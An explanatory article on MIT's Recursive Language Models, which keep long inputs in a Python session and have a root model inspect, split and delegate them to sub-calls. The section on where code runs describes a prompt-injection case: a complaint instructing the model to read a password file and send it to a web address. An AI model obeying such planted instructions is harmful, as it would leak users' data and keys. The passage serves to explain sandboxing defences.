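# How MIT's Recursive Language Models read long inputs through a Python environment

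## Why long inputs are hard for language models, and what an RLM is

A Recursive Language Model, or RLM, is a program that lets an ordinary language model work on texts longer than it could reliably read in one go. The program holds the text in a Python session, outside the model. The model writes code to read parts of the text, send fragments to further model calls and assemble an answer from the replies. Alex L. Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed the design in October 2025. It suits inputs such as a large code base or a collection of a thousand documents.

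### What fits in the window

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in during one call. The instructions, the question, the document and any earlier conversation must all fit in this window, and the answer usually must too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is typical. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with a maximum of 922,000 for input and 128,000 for any one answer.

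Leading models at the end of 2026 usually have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists the same figure for Google's model. Converting tokens to pages gives only a sense of scale. A million tokens is roughly 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point Arial by the conversion in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, but about 2,500 pages by the one in Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

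GPT-5, the OpenAI model used in many of the MIT experiments, could take in 272,000 tokens, or about 400 of those A4 sheets. Some other models could already take in more when the experiments began in 2025. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that works on document retrieval, notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a million-token window in early 2024 and that Meta's Llama 4 later reached 10 million.

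Many documents that overflowed GPT-5's window would therefore fit into a current model's, but OpenAI doubles the input price of any GPT-6.2 Astra request above 272,000 input tokens. At TrustList's prices, filling the window once costs about $14.75 for the input alone. Some inputs would still not fit, such as the largest in the MIT tests, at around 10 million tokens. The more difficult problem, however, starts well before the window is full.

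### Context rot

Context rot is the loss of accuracy as the text in a model's context window grows, even below the limit. *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow* (2026), a commentary on ways of managing long inputs, calls it a problem of quality, not capacity. A service usually returns an error when a text exceeds the window, but when the text fits, the model can overlook much of it and still give a fluent answer, with no sign to the user that anything was missed.

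The evidence for context rot that most directly concerns input length comes from Chroma, whose researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, on tasks that stayed equally difficult as the input got longer. Many long-input tests don't separate length from difficulty. For example, if a model has to trace connections through a network, a longer input means a bigger network, so a falling score could come from the length or from the harder problem.

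Chroma started from a popular test called needle in a haystack, in which the tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks the model for it. Models score almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that long inputs are more or less a solved problem, as many people have concluded, because in the standard version the question and the needle share their wording. One of Chroma's own questions is about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the easiest needles refer to a best writing tip from a college classmate. Someone searching a 300-page contract rarely knows the exact words to look for. A harder benchmark, NoLiMa, removes the overlap. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. NoLiMa's flaw, which Chroma points out, is that it mixes search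 with general knowledge, because the model must already know where the museum is.

Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, ranging from near-paraphrases to loosely related sentences, and measured how close each one was to the question using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The researchers then placed every needle at eleven positions in texts of eight different lengths. In short texts, the stronger models found even the loosely related needles. Accuracy fell as the filler grew, and it fell faster when the question and needle had less wording in common. The same models had found the same needles in short texts, so the questions themselves were not too hard for them. The needle's position in the text made no notable difference.

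Filler that resembles the answer lowers accuracy more than other filler. For one easy needle, Chroma wrote four distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that do not quite answer the question, such as a tip from a college professor or the classmate's worst advice instead of the best. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the text got longer. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Real collections of documents are full of distractors (earlier drafts of a contract, superseded figures, two customers with the same surname), so tests without them probably understate the problem.

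Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that a big window does not replace retrieval, though it published its code so that others can repeat the tests. The needle experiments are better controlled than some of the others. In another task, the models had to copy out a long series of repeated words, so the required answer grew with the input, and it is again unclear whether input length alone caused the drop in accuracy. The larger limitation is that the tests used models from mid-2025, so they don't show how steeply accuracy falls in Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A new model's window size doesn't show this either, since it measures only how much input the model will accept.

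Zhang uses the term a little more broadly. In *Alex L. Zhang*, a Scientific American profile, he describes a model that can do task A and task B separately but does worse when given both at once. His example adds a second task, whereas Chroma kept the task fixed and added irrelevant text. In both cases, an engineer would try giving each model call less to handle.

### How the work grows with the text

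Context rot means that a model gets worse at the same task as the text gets longer. Often a longer text also requires more work, and how much more depends on the question. For example, a file might contain 1,000 customer complaints, one per line.

"Which customer found a wasp in the kettle?" can be answered from one line. Someone has to find that line, but there is only one judgement to make, even in a file of 10,000 lines, so the work is constant. "How many complaints are about delivery?" requires a judgement on every line, so the work is linear, or proportional to the length. "Which pairs of complaints describe the same fault?" may require comparing every line with every other. For *n* lines there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for the 1,000 complaints. This work is quadratic, meaning that it grows roughly with the square of the length, so doubling the number of lines gives about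 four times as many pairs.

| Lines in the file | Judgements to find one fact | Judgements to label every line | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 49,995,000 |

Needle-in-a-haystack tests all belong in the second column of this table, which is another reason to be wary of them. A model can score perfectly on them and still miscount the delivery complaints, because counting requires it to attend to the whole file and keep track of a thousand small decisions in one pass.

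In the quadratic case, the answer can also be too long for a model to write at once, however well it reads the input. If one pair in five qualifies, the full answer lists 99,900 pairs. At five tokens a pair, that is about half a million tokens, roughly four times what GPT-6.2 Astra can write in one answer.

A program can sometimes greatly reduce the number of judgements a model makes in the quadratic case. The model can label each of the 1,000 complaints by fault, which takes 1,000 judgements, and ordinary code can then compare the labels of all 499,500 pairs in well under a second. But if the model has to read two complaints side by side to see whether they match, it still has to make about half a million judgements.

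### What people did before

*Long context needs recursion not bigger windows*, a commentary on the MIT work, describes the industry's main response to long inputs as larger context windows, with a few other methods added where those are not enough. Retrieval searches the collection for the passages most relevant to the question and gives the model only those. Compaction replaces earlier text with a summary when the window fills up. Tool-using agents are models that read a long input a portion at a time by running searches, opening files and executing code over many steps. All three help, but retrieval works best when the answer is in a few passages and helps little when it depends on every line, and a summary may omit a detail needed for a later question. Agents are the most similar to the RLM, and people disagree about how much the two differ.

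### The proposal and its publication

Zhang and Khattab first described RLMs in a blog post in October 2025. Scientific American places the post in 2024, six weeks into Zhang's first year of graduate school, but the post is dated 2025 and reports experiments with GPT-5, which did not exist in 2024. A full paper, *Recursive Language Models*, followed on the preprint server arXiv on 31 December 2025, with the MIT computer scientist Tim Kraska as a third author. On 26 January 2026, a TechTalks article also titled *Recursive Language Models* introduced the work as a framework for "infinite context", a claim that tests on 10 million tokens cannot support. The three researchers revised the paper on 28 January and 11 May 2026.

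### An RLM from the outside, and its four steps

An RLM takes in text and returns text like any other language model, so a developer can substitute it for a plain model without rewriting the surrounding software, as TechTalks notes. The same article compares the design to how a computer manages memory, with a small, fast working memory and a large, slow disk from which the machine fetches data as needed. The RLM's context window corresponds to the working memory. The comparison leaves out that the model in an RLM decides what to fetch by writing code, whereas a computer usually follows fixed rules.

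An RLM works in four steps: store, inspect, call and combine. It first stores the input as a variable in a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a programming session that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables between pieces. The model that receives the question, called the root model, also gets some general facts about the stored text, such as its length, but the 1,000 complaints are not placed in its window.

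Next, the root model inspects the complaints. It might write one line of code to print the first 500 characters, which would show that each complaint has a date, a name and a message, and another to search for the word "wasp". Only what the code prints enters the model's context window. These steps may be enough to find the complaint about the wasp in the kettle.

Counting the delivery complaints is harder because no keyword catches them all ("still waiting for my parcel" doesn't contain the word "delivery"). The root model writes a loop that splits the file into batches and calls a language model, often a smaller and cheaper one, to label each line in a batch. Each call contains a short text and a simple request, the conditions under which the models Chroma tested did best.

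In the last step, the code combines the replies. They come back as variables in the same session, so the code can count labels, match pairs or join text without passing everything through the root model again. The code can also build the answer in a variable and return it, so an RLM can return a list of 99,900 pairs that no single model call could write out.

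## The loop that keeps the document outside the model

An RLM stores, inspects, calls and combines in a single loop. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab set it out in their paper as Algorithm 1, which is only about ten lines long. With plainer names for its parts, it looks like this:

```
1  session = start_python(prompt)
2  add_function(session, sub_call)
3  history = facts_about(session)
4  repeat:
5      code = root_model(history)
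6      printed = run(session, code)
7      history = history + code + facts_about(printed)
8      if the session has a Final value:
9          return that value
```

### The algorithm line by line

Line 1 opens a Python session and stores the user's prompt in it as a variable. For the file of customer complaints, the variable holds all 1,000 lines as one long string. An ordinary laptop can hold even ten million tokens in memory, since they come to about 40 million characters at roughly four characters per token. The root model gets a name for the text instead of the text. The paper calls this name a symbolic handle. If the variable is named `context`, the code `context[:500]` refers to the first 500 characters without containing any of them, and the code stays equally short however long the text is.

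Line 2 adds a function to the session, so that code running there can call a language model on any piece of text.

Line 3 starts the history, which contains everything the root model will read when it is called. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the history is its only record of earlier steps. At the start, the history holds metadata about the stored text: its length, a short prefix and how to access parts of it. The metadata has a constant size, so the root initially reads no more for a file of 10,000 complaints than for a file of 10.

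Taken literally, Algorithm 1 puts the question in the variable too, because the prompt is everything the user sends. If the user typed a question below 1,000 complaints, a short prefix would not include it, and the root would have to search for it. Working versions avoid this by showing the question to the root directly. In the researchers' own code library, a developer can pass a separate, optional text that only the root model sees, according to the documentation page *Using the RLM Client*. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, built its own version that puts the request directly into the root's window and keeps only the accompanying data outside, as it describes in *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*.

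Lines 5 to 7 make up one turn. The root reads the history and writes some code, the software runs the code in the session, and the session keeps any variables the code creates. Suppose the root splits the complaints at the line breaks, saves the result as `lines` and prints how many there are. The history grows by a line or two of code and the number 1,000. The list, which holds another copy of the whole file, stays in the session, where code in later turns can use it.

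In line 7, the software adds all of the root's code to the history but, again, only metadata about the printed text, such as its length and a short prefix. If the code has set the variable `Final`, the software returns that variable's value to the user. Otherwise, the loop returns to line 5.

### Why printed output has to be short

If the software added everything printed to the history, the root could write `print(context)` and the entire document would enter its window on the next turn, even though line 1 had kept it out. A root model could easily do this by accident, for example by printing a list of 1,000 labelled complaints to check the labels. Shortening the output removes this risk and, according to the paper, also forces the root to handle long strings through variables and sub-calls.

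Later implementations limit the output of each turn. The *RLM* documentation for DSPy, a popular programming framework, gives a default limit of 10,000 characters, and Prime Intellect's default is 8,192. At four characters per token, these limits are roughly 2,500 and 2,000 tokens, and developers can change both. When a block of code prints nothing, DSPy sends the model a reminder that it may have forgotten to print.

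If a search finds 300 complaints that mention a refund but a tight limit cuts the output off after the first 40, the root may treat those 40 as the full set. The length in the metadata helps because it shows the root that there was more. The root can then print the next part, count the matches in code or pass the whole list to a sub-call.

### How many turns fit in the window

Even with short outputs, the history grows every turn, and it has to fit in the root's context window. If the window holds *K* tokens, the opening instructions take *m* tokens, and each turn adds at most *c*, then the history is at most *m* + *tc* tokens long after *t* turns, so the root can run for at least (*K* − *m*)/*c* turns. The opening instructions are usually short compared with the window, and the researchers leave out *m* and write *K*/*c*.

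GPT-5 has a window of 272,000 tokens. If each turn adds 4,000 tokens (1,500 of code and 2,500 of printed text), *K*/*c* is 68 turns, or 67 if the opening instructions take 3,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers also tested, had a window of about 32,000 tokens, so it would get 8 turns at the same rate.

In 68 turns, the root would read at most 170,000 tokens of printed text, or 1.7% of a 10-million-token input. It can't process the rest by reading it, whatever it prints.

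But the bound applies only to the root's turns, and each turn can launch any number of sub-calls. The system prompt for GPT-5 gives the capacity of one sub-call as about 500,000 characters, so a single turn that loops through about 80 sub-calls could cover all 40 million characters of a 10-million-token input. The root's history would still grow by no more than 4,000 tokens, because the fragments go into the context windows of the models that read them and the replies are stored in variables.

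The calculation assumes that *c* covers both the code and the output. Algorithm 1 shortens only the output, so a root that writes long programs, or copies passages of the document into them, uses up its window faster. In one training run, the researchers let the model write at most 4,096 tokens per turn, for at most 20 turns.

They do not regard *K*/*c* as a fundamental limit, because the software could move the history into a variable too, and they add that a developer would normally want to cap the number of turns anyway. Their library stops after 30 turns by default and then requires a final answer. DSPy stops after 20 and makes one more model call to extract the best answer it can from the history. At 4,000 tokens a turn, 30 turns add 120,000 tokens, less than half of GPT-5's window, so in practice a run often reaches the cap before it fills the window.

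An early cap may also help accuracy. By turn 60 in the example, the root would be reading almost 240,000 tokens of old code and output. Context rot applies to that history as much as to any other text, so the root probably stops working well before its context window is full. The library has an optional setting that summarises the history as it grows, according to its README file, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*. This compaction can lose details, but they are easier to recover than in an ordinary agent because the document and the variables remain intact in the session, where the root can look them up again.

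### The same loop with the document in the window

For contrast, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab present Algorithm 2, which they call deceptively similar. It also has a loop and can run code and call other models. The first flaw they list is that its history begins with the list of available actions followed by the user's entire prompt.

The prompt now takes up |*P*| tokens of the context window, which leaves room for about (*K* − |*P*|)/*c* turns. Under the same assumptions as before, a 200,000-token prompt leaves GPT-5 with 72,000 tokens, enough for 18 turns. GPT-5 also processes the whole prompt again on every turn, for a total of 3.6 million tokens over the run, and is exposed to context rot each time. An RLM working on the same prompt would still have 67 or 68 turns, and would begin each one with only the history of its own work in its context.

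A prompt of 10 million tokens leaves Algorithm 2 no room for even one turn. Whenever the history exceeds the window, the algorithm compacts it. The compacted version may be enough to find the general mood of the complaints, but it is a poor basis for counting those about delivery.

The flaw concerns text that arrives in the prompt. If the user saves the complaints as a file and gives a coding agent the file's name, the agent also starts with an almost empty window. The paper's objection is that such agents fetch snippets into the window until it is full. How quickly the window fills depends on the agent. One that reads files in small portions and saves its results to disk behaves much like the root model in Algorithm 1. Algorithm 2 represents the worse case, in which the full output of every action goes into the history.

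### What the system prompt contains

Nobody had trained GPT-5 to work inside this loop, so the researchers explained it in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. They used the same prompt for all their main long-input tasks. The prompt instructs the model to answer a query about a "context", which it can examine through a Python session over repeated turns until it gives a final answer.

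The software then fills in the input's type, its total length in characters and the lengths of its pieces. The template differs slightly from Algorithm 1. It has no slot for a prefix, so the root has to print the opening of the text itself. The list of lengths also isn't strictly constant in size, since a collection of 1,000 documents would produce 1,000 numbers unless the software shortened the list. The full list would still take only a few thousand tokens, compared with millions for the documents.

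The prompt then describes three things the root can use. The variable `context` holds the input, and the prompt urges the root to check its contents. The function `llm_query` sends text to another model and returns the reply. The `print` function shows results, but the prompt warns that long outputs will be cut short. It therefore recommends passing a variable to `llm_query` when the root needs to know what the text means, and storing partial results in other variables, which it calls buffers.

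The prompt instructs the root to look through the entire context before answering, and to plan and act in the same reply instead of announcing what it is about to do. The root must put its code between triple backticks with the label `repl`, which lets the software separate code from commentary. The prompt also explains how to mark the final answer and gives sample programs for splitting a text. In one sample, the comment describes five pieces, but the code makes ten.

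The root's behaviour in the experiments was partly a response to this wording. The prompt "strongly encouraged" GPT-5 to use sub-calls as much as possible, so GPT-5's readiness to delegate is weak evidence of what it would do without that encouragement. Qwen3-Coder, a larger model from the same family as Qwen3-8B, reacted differently to the same text, and the researchers had to add a warning against making too many sub-calls.

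### Where the code runs

Algorithm 1 leaves open which computer runs the root's code, and this matters for safety, because the root writes the code during the run and in normal use no person checks it first. The researchers maintain a code library, `rlms`, that lets a developer choose. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists version 0.1.3 on the library's page there, also titled *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, and verified the files on 26 June 2026. The library offers seven settings:

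| Setting | Where the code runs | What separates it from the host program |
|---|---|---|
| `local` (default) | Inside the host program's own process | Restrictions on some Python functions |
| `ipython` | In the same process or a second one | With a second process, separate variables and a hard time limit |
| `docker` | In a container on the same machine | Its own files, network and processes |
| `modal`, `prime`, `daytona`, `e2b` | In a cloud sandbox | A separate machine |

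The host program is the application that started the RLM, such as a company's customer-service software. By default, Python's `exec` function, which executes text as code, runs the root's code inside that program. This is fast and needs no setup. The documentation page *LocalREPL* explains that the session blocks a few risky functions, including `eval`, `compile` and `exec` itself, but still allows `open`, which reads and writes files. The session also shares the host's memory and does not isolate the network. Another page, *REPL Environments*, states that the code has the same privileges as the host program.

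These privileges become a problem when a stranger can write part of the input. One of the 1,000 complaints might just be an instruction telling the model, for example, to open a file of passwords and send the contents to a web address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The root may never print that complaint, but a sub-call that labels it could pass the instruction back in its reply. If the root obeyed, its code would already have access to the host's files and network. The code can often get the API key billed for the model calls too, since the library's quick test reads it from the host's settings.

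The library's developers consider the default reasonable for low-risk local work such as simple benchmarking, but problematic where prompts or tools can interact with malicious users, and they advise against using it in production.

Blocking more functions would help only up to a point. *EffGen* (2026) describes a different system for running AI agents, which removes Python's built-in functions from the session, but the paper still lists ways around such filters. The system relies on time limits to stop endless loops and memory limits to stop code from exhausting the machine, and the paper recommends a Docker container for production.

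Docker gives the code its own file system, network and set of processes, as the library's *DockerREPL* page explains. When the code makes a sub-call, the container passes the request to the host, which contacts the model. The library's README describes the container as fully isolated, but its *REPL Environments* page groups Docker with the non-isolated options because it runs on the same machine. The non-isolated label seems the better guide for hostile inputs, since containers normally share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there could let code escape the container.

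The cloud settings avoid that problem by running the code on another computer. With `modal`, each session gets a temporary machine, which *ModalREPL* recommends for untrusted code and sensitive data. A small program on that machine queues the sub-calls. The host collects them, forwards them to the model and posts the replies back, and this extra traffic takes time. The `prime` setting was still in beta in June 2026, and the authors had noticed it ran slowly.

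A separate machine protects the host, but not necessarily the document. The session has to contain the complaints, so if it can reach the internet, injected code could send customers' names and messages elsewhere. DSPy treats all model-written code as untrusted and by default runs it in a sandbox with no access to the network or to files. By contrast, the third-party tool CodeWhale ran model-written Python without asking the user, a vulnerability that VulnCheck's advisory *CodeWhale rlm_eval before 0.8.64 Remote Code Execution* rates as high severity.

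None of these sandboxes can stop an injected instruction from leading the root to a wrong answer or a large bill. The limit on turns doesn't prevent a large bill, because a single turn can launch thousands of sub-calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe the best ways to build guardrails for RLMs as "highly underexplored" and leave runaway sub-call costs to future work. In the same passage, they say sandboxed sessions could make RLMs faster and cheaper, but they don't discuss hostile inputs.

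## How the model inspects, searches and splits the text

Before a root model sends anything to a sub-call, it has to inspect the stored text and select which parts to send. It does this with ordinary Python, which can usually scan millions of words in about a second.

### Looking at the format

The root usually starts by printing a small sample. For the file of complaints, its first piece of code might be:

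```python
print(len(context))
print(context[:500])
print(context[-500:])
lines = context.splitlines()
print(len(lines))
print(lines[:3])
```

The last 500 characters are worth printing as well as the first, because files often end with something different, such as a footer or further instructions. The number of lines gives a rough idea of how much work there is.

In one run that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe, Qwen3-Coder had to classify a list of general-knowledge questions. It printed the length of the text (76,803 characters), the first 500 characters and then the first ten lines. Each entry had a date, a user number and, after the word "Instance:", a question. The text had 794 lines but, according to its opening sentence, only 787 questions, so counting lines would have given seven too many.

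A root can recover from misreading the format if it checks its work. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) show a run on a similar file of 6,374 questions, by a model they had trained as an RLM. The root tried to remove the introduction by keeping only lines that contained a colon, but the introduction also contained one. It printed ten lines of the result, which showed the mistake, and on the next turn it kept only the text after "Instance:". Without this check, it would have sent the introduction to a sub-call as though it were a question.

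GPT-5 tends to write one block of code and wait for the output, whereas Qwen3-Coder often writes several blocks in the same turn. This saves turns, but Qwen3-Coder writes the later blocks before the earlier ones have produced any output.

### Searching for words

Once the root knows the format, it can search for words from the question. This code finds complaints about refunds:

```python
import re
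pattern = r"refund|money back"
for match in re.finditer(pattern, context, re.IGNORECASE):
    start = max(0, match.start() - 100)
    print(context[start:match.end() + 100])
```

The pattern is a regular expression (regex), which describes the strings to look for. The vertical bar means "or". The code prints each match with up to 100 characters on either side, because the word "refund" alone doesn't show whether a customer wants a refund or has already received one.

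A sample program in the paper's prompt for RLMs without sub-calls looks for sections that contain "magic" or "number" and prints the first 500 characters of each one. If the word first appears after that point, the printed text won't include it.

Sometimes the root can complete a task with a search alone. In another run by the trained model, the input was a long list of links between nodes in a network, and the task was to find every node that linked to a particular one. The root printed the start and end of the list, wrote a single regex, found all ten nodes and submitted them. It took three turns and made no sub-calls. One regex was enough because every link was written in the same form. The prompt in that study recommends reading the text directly when a keyword or regex search would settle the answer, and saving sub-calls for text that won't fit or needs interpretation.

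### Finding one festival in 1,000 documents

The clearest example of keyword search in the original paper is GPT-5's run on query 74 of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that require evidence from a large set of documents. The input was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The question asks who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a township's annual festival. It says the festival is named after a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and gives some clues about the festival's history, but doesn't name the stew, the township or the country.

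GPT-5 began with a keyword search, although its system prompt contains no example of one. It searched for nine terms:

- "dinengdeng", "pinakbet" and "bagoong"
- "Agoo" and "La Union"
- "festival", "beauty pageant", "Miss" and "Dinengdeng Festival"

Only "beauty pageant" comes directly from the question. Dinengdeng and pinakbet are vegetable stews from the northern Philippines, bagoong is a fermented fish or shrimp paste, and Agoo is a town in the province of La Union. GPT-5 had evidently guessed the answer to half the question before it looked at any documents, and used the search to test the guess.

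The code shown in the paper searches for plain strings and ignores case, though the paper calls these searches regex queries. For each term, the code collected up to five matches with 400 characters on either side. The whole search took 0.158 seconds and could print at most about 36,000 characters, or 9,000 tokens, roughly 0.1% of the input.

One snippet came from `context[6]`, the seventh document, since Python indexes start at zero. GPT-5 passed that document to a sub-call, which named Maria Dalmacio as the likely winner, and stored the reply in a variable. It then checked the result with two more sub-calls. The first reread the document, confirmed that it described the thirteenth festival, and returned the year (2017), the title (Miss Agoo 2017) and the winner's full name, Maria Camille Dalmacio. The second removed the middle name, because the question asked only for a first and last name,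 and the final answer was correct.

Both rounds of sub-calls used the same document, so the second could catch a misreading but was less likely to reveal that GPT-5 had chosen the wrong festival. The thirteenth-year detail did support the choice of festival, because if the festival was held every year, it began in about 2005, which fits the question's range of 1995 to 2005. The final check did not cover the other clues, such as the competition whose three winners all came from one province.

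The run cost $0.079. At the rate the paper uses for GPT-5-mini, reading all 8.3 million tokens once would cost about $2.08, or 26 times as much. RLM runs with GPT-5 on this benchmark cost $0.99 on average, so query 74 was an unusually cheap success. The document's position may also have helped, because a search for a common word like "festival" that stops after five matches is much less likely to reach document 700 than document 7. A search for "miss" is even less likely to get that far, because the code also matches it inside "mission" and "dismiss".

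### Splitting the text

When a search can't narrow the text enough, the root has to split it into pieces for sub-calls. There are four common ways to do this:

```python
by_length = [context[i:i + 100_000]
             for i in range(0, len(context), 100_000)]
by_line = context.splitlines()
by_heading = re.split(r"\n(?=### )", context)
by_document = [docs[i:i + 10] for i in range(0, len(docs), 10)]
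```

Splitting by length works on any text and gives pieces of a predictable size, but it ignores where sentences and topics end. Splitting by line suits lists such as the complaints, where each line is a separate item. The third version cuts before every heading marked with three hash signs and keeps the heading with its section. Sections vary in length, so one could be too long for a sub-call. The last version assumes the input is already a list of documents, `docs`, and groups them in tens, as the GPT-5 prompt suggests.

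The prompt's sample code for splitting text by heading starts its loop at the first heading, so it skips any text before that. In a report, the skipped text could be the summary.

The root model can combine searching and splitting. For inputs too large to send in full, Zhang and colleagues recommend in their newer prompt that the model first filter the text with Python, or make a cheap pass over everything and then a closer one over what remains. Sometimes splitting alone is enough. To answer a question about a 900,000-token code base, GPT-5 divided the code into parts, used sub-calls to look for clues in each, and gave the clues to a final sub-call, which chose the correct answer, in a run that cost $0.27.

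### When the wording gives no clue

Keyword search should fail when the relevant text shares no words with the question. In query 74, GPT-5 avoided this problem by adding its own search terms, which was possible because it could search for dishes and towns by name. But if an analyst wanted every tweet that mocks people for treating a war as entertainment, no list of words would find them all, because the tweets may be ironic.

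*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) is a set of search problems of this kind. One has 72,122 tweets, with about 12 relevant to each query on average. The researchers tested keyword search, embedding-based search and agents that rewrite their own queries. They scored them with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. All scored poorly, often close to zero. Yet GPT-5.2 could reliably pick out the relevant documents when the researchers put them into a large pool of similar ones, so the difficulty was in retrieving them for the model.

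Specialised training helps only a little. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes a search model trained for these problems. The model scored between 0.171 and 0.281 on four of the tasks, still better than a search agent built on GPT-5.2.

None of those systems was an RLM, but Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs on one of the problems, which was to find mathematical questions that can be solved with the same proof technique. The collection was about 278,000 tokens long. An RLM using Qwen3.8-27B scored 13.5 out of 100, slightly below the 15.6 that the same model scored with the whole collection in its context window. Three kinds of training raised the RLM's score to between 15.2 and 20.0.

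One remedy is to read everything, as the trained root did in another of the researchers' printed runs. It had to find chatbot conversations in which the AI insisted that a role it was playing was its real identity. It sent each of 300 conversations to a separate sub-call for a relevance score, then sorted them. The ranking scored 0.77 on a version of the same measure that counts the first 50 results. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method works. The method would also be hard to scale up, since a single question over the full OBLIQ-Bench collection would take 507,729 sub-calls, one for each conversation.

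### When every line needs a judgement

As with the delivery complaints, no keyword finds every general-knowledge question that asks for a number. If the root searched for "how many", it would find the question about how many years a law firm practised in Los Angeles but miss one that begins "What is the quantity of American soldiers". Adding more patterns would help, but the root could not determine how many questions it was still missing.

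When Zhang, Kraska and Khattab removed sub-calls, Qwen3-Coder could no longer classify questions by meaning in such tasks and had to use keyword rules instead.

A count can be misleading, as in one run by Pi, a coding agent that Zhang and colleagues also trained. Pi had to decide which of two labels was more common in a list of 787 questions. The labels were not in the file, but Pi asked a helper agent to count them with a shell command. The helper returned 12 for one label and 1 for the other, and Pi's answer happened to be correct. On a file eight times as long, Pi made the same requests, received the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was wrong this time.

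### When a split cuts a passage in two

The sample programs in the paper's prompt split text without overlap, and the paper does not measure how much this reduces accuracy. The risk of splitting a passage depends mostly on its length. If the root model cuts the text every 100,000 characters, a 500-character complaint has about a 1 in 200 chance of being split, and a 20,000-character argument in a legal document has about a 1 in 5 chance.

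A simple fix is to start each piece slightly before the previous one ends:

```python
size, overlap = 100_000, 1_000
pieces = [context[i:i + size]
          for i in range(0, len(context), size - overlap)]
```

Any passage of up to 1,000 characters now appears whole in at least one piece. But a complaint inside an overlap appears in two pieces, so a program that adds up the counts from each piece would count it twice. Splitting between lines is safer for counting.

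Even a clean split can separate things that belong together. A contract may define "the Goods" on page 2 and use the term on page 90, and a sub-call given only page 90 has to interpret the term without its definition. The root model could add the definitions to every piece if it found them while inspecting the text.

### When the model's first guess is wrong

If GPT-5 had guessed in Query 74 that the stew was Thai and the search had found nothing, the code would have printed "No hits" and the root could have tried another country. A wrong guess is more dangerous when the search does find something. GPT-5 also searched for pinakbet, and an article about a pinakbet festival with its own beauty pageant could have led it to a plausible but wrong name. The best protection is to check each candidate against clues that weren't used in the search. General search terms such as "beauty pageant" also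 help because they can find documents that don't fit the guess.

A model can also rely on what it already knows instead of searching. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which tried to reproduce the RLM results, describes a run in which sub-calls led the model to answer with the "nuclear magic numbers", a set of values from physics, instead of looking in the prompt. The study attributes this to recursion that went too deep. In query 74, by contrast, GPT-5 used its knowledge only to choose where to look and took the answer from the document.

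### Why the first plan matters

How the root breaks up a task, which the researchers call its decomposition, has a large effect on the result. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested this with GPT-5 on OOLONG, the source of the lists of general-knowledge questions. They varied the examples in the system prompt and classified the first decomposition the root tried in each run.

Adding example trajectories greatly improved both the first decomposition and the final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. Unrelated examples can't help the root classify questions, so they probably help by showing it how to inspect the text, split it, send out the pieces and collect the replies.

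The researchers also found that the root often recovers from a bad first decomposition, but the first attempt still affects overall performance. One likely reason is that a failed attempt uses up turns and clutters the history. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the better start, because the examples may also have improved the later steps.

Guidance in the prompt may matter less once a model has been trained as an RLM. Zhang and colleagues repeated their training experiments without the long instructions on planning and delegating, and found little difference on five of six tasks. On the sixth, which involves finding repeated requests in a very long conversation, the model learned a method that ran into context-window problems on longer inputs.

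## Calling models on fragments, and what the calls cost

When the root model selects text that Python alone can't interpret, its code sends that text to another model. The root model controls the number of these sub-calls, which can range from about ten to several thousand for similar tasks.

### Two functions for calling a model

The function `llm_query` sends text to a plain model and returns the reply as a string. The sub-model has no Python session and gets only one turn. It also sees nothing except the text that the code passes to it, so the code has to include the instructions every time:

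```python
batch = "\n".join(lines[0:50])
labels = llm_query(
    "Label each complaint as delivery, refund or other. "
    "Return one label per line.\n\n" + batch)
```

In their GPT-5 experiments, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. DSPy uses the same model for both unless the developer chooses another, and its documentation suggests a cheaper one.

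The function `rlm_query` starts a nested RLM. The text passed to it becomes the `context` variable of a new Python session, and a model works through that text over several turns, as the root does with the full input. The new session can't access the root's variables. In their prompt, the researchers recommend `rlm_query` for sub-tasks that need their own plan for splitting the text, and warn that it is slower and more expensive. If one of the 1,000 complaints came with a 300-page attachment, the root might use `rlm_query` for that complaint and `llm_query` for the other 999.

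At the maximum recursion depth, `rlm_query` falls back to `llm_query`, so RLMs can't keep starting further RLMs forever. But a plain model can't split the 300 pages into parts as a nested RLM could. It has to read them all in its own context window, which risks context rot.

### How to count recursion depth

Recursion depth is the number of levels of calls that the software allows below the root:

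| Maximum depth | What the root's code can call |
|---|---|
| 0 | No models, only Python |
| 1 | Plain models |
| 2 | RLMs whose own code can call plain models |
| 3 | RLMs that can start one further level of RLMs |

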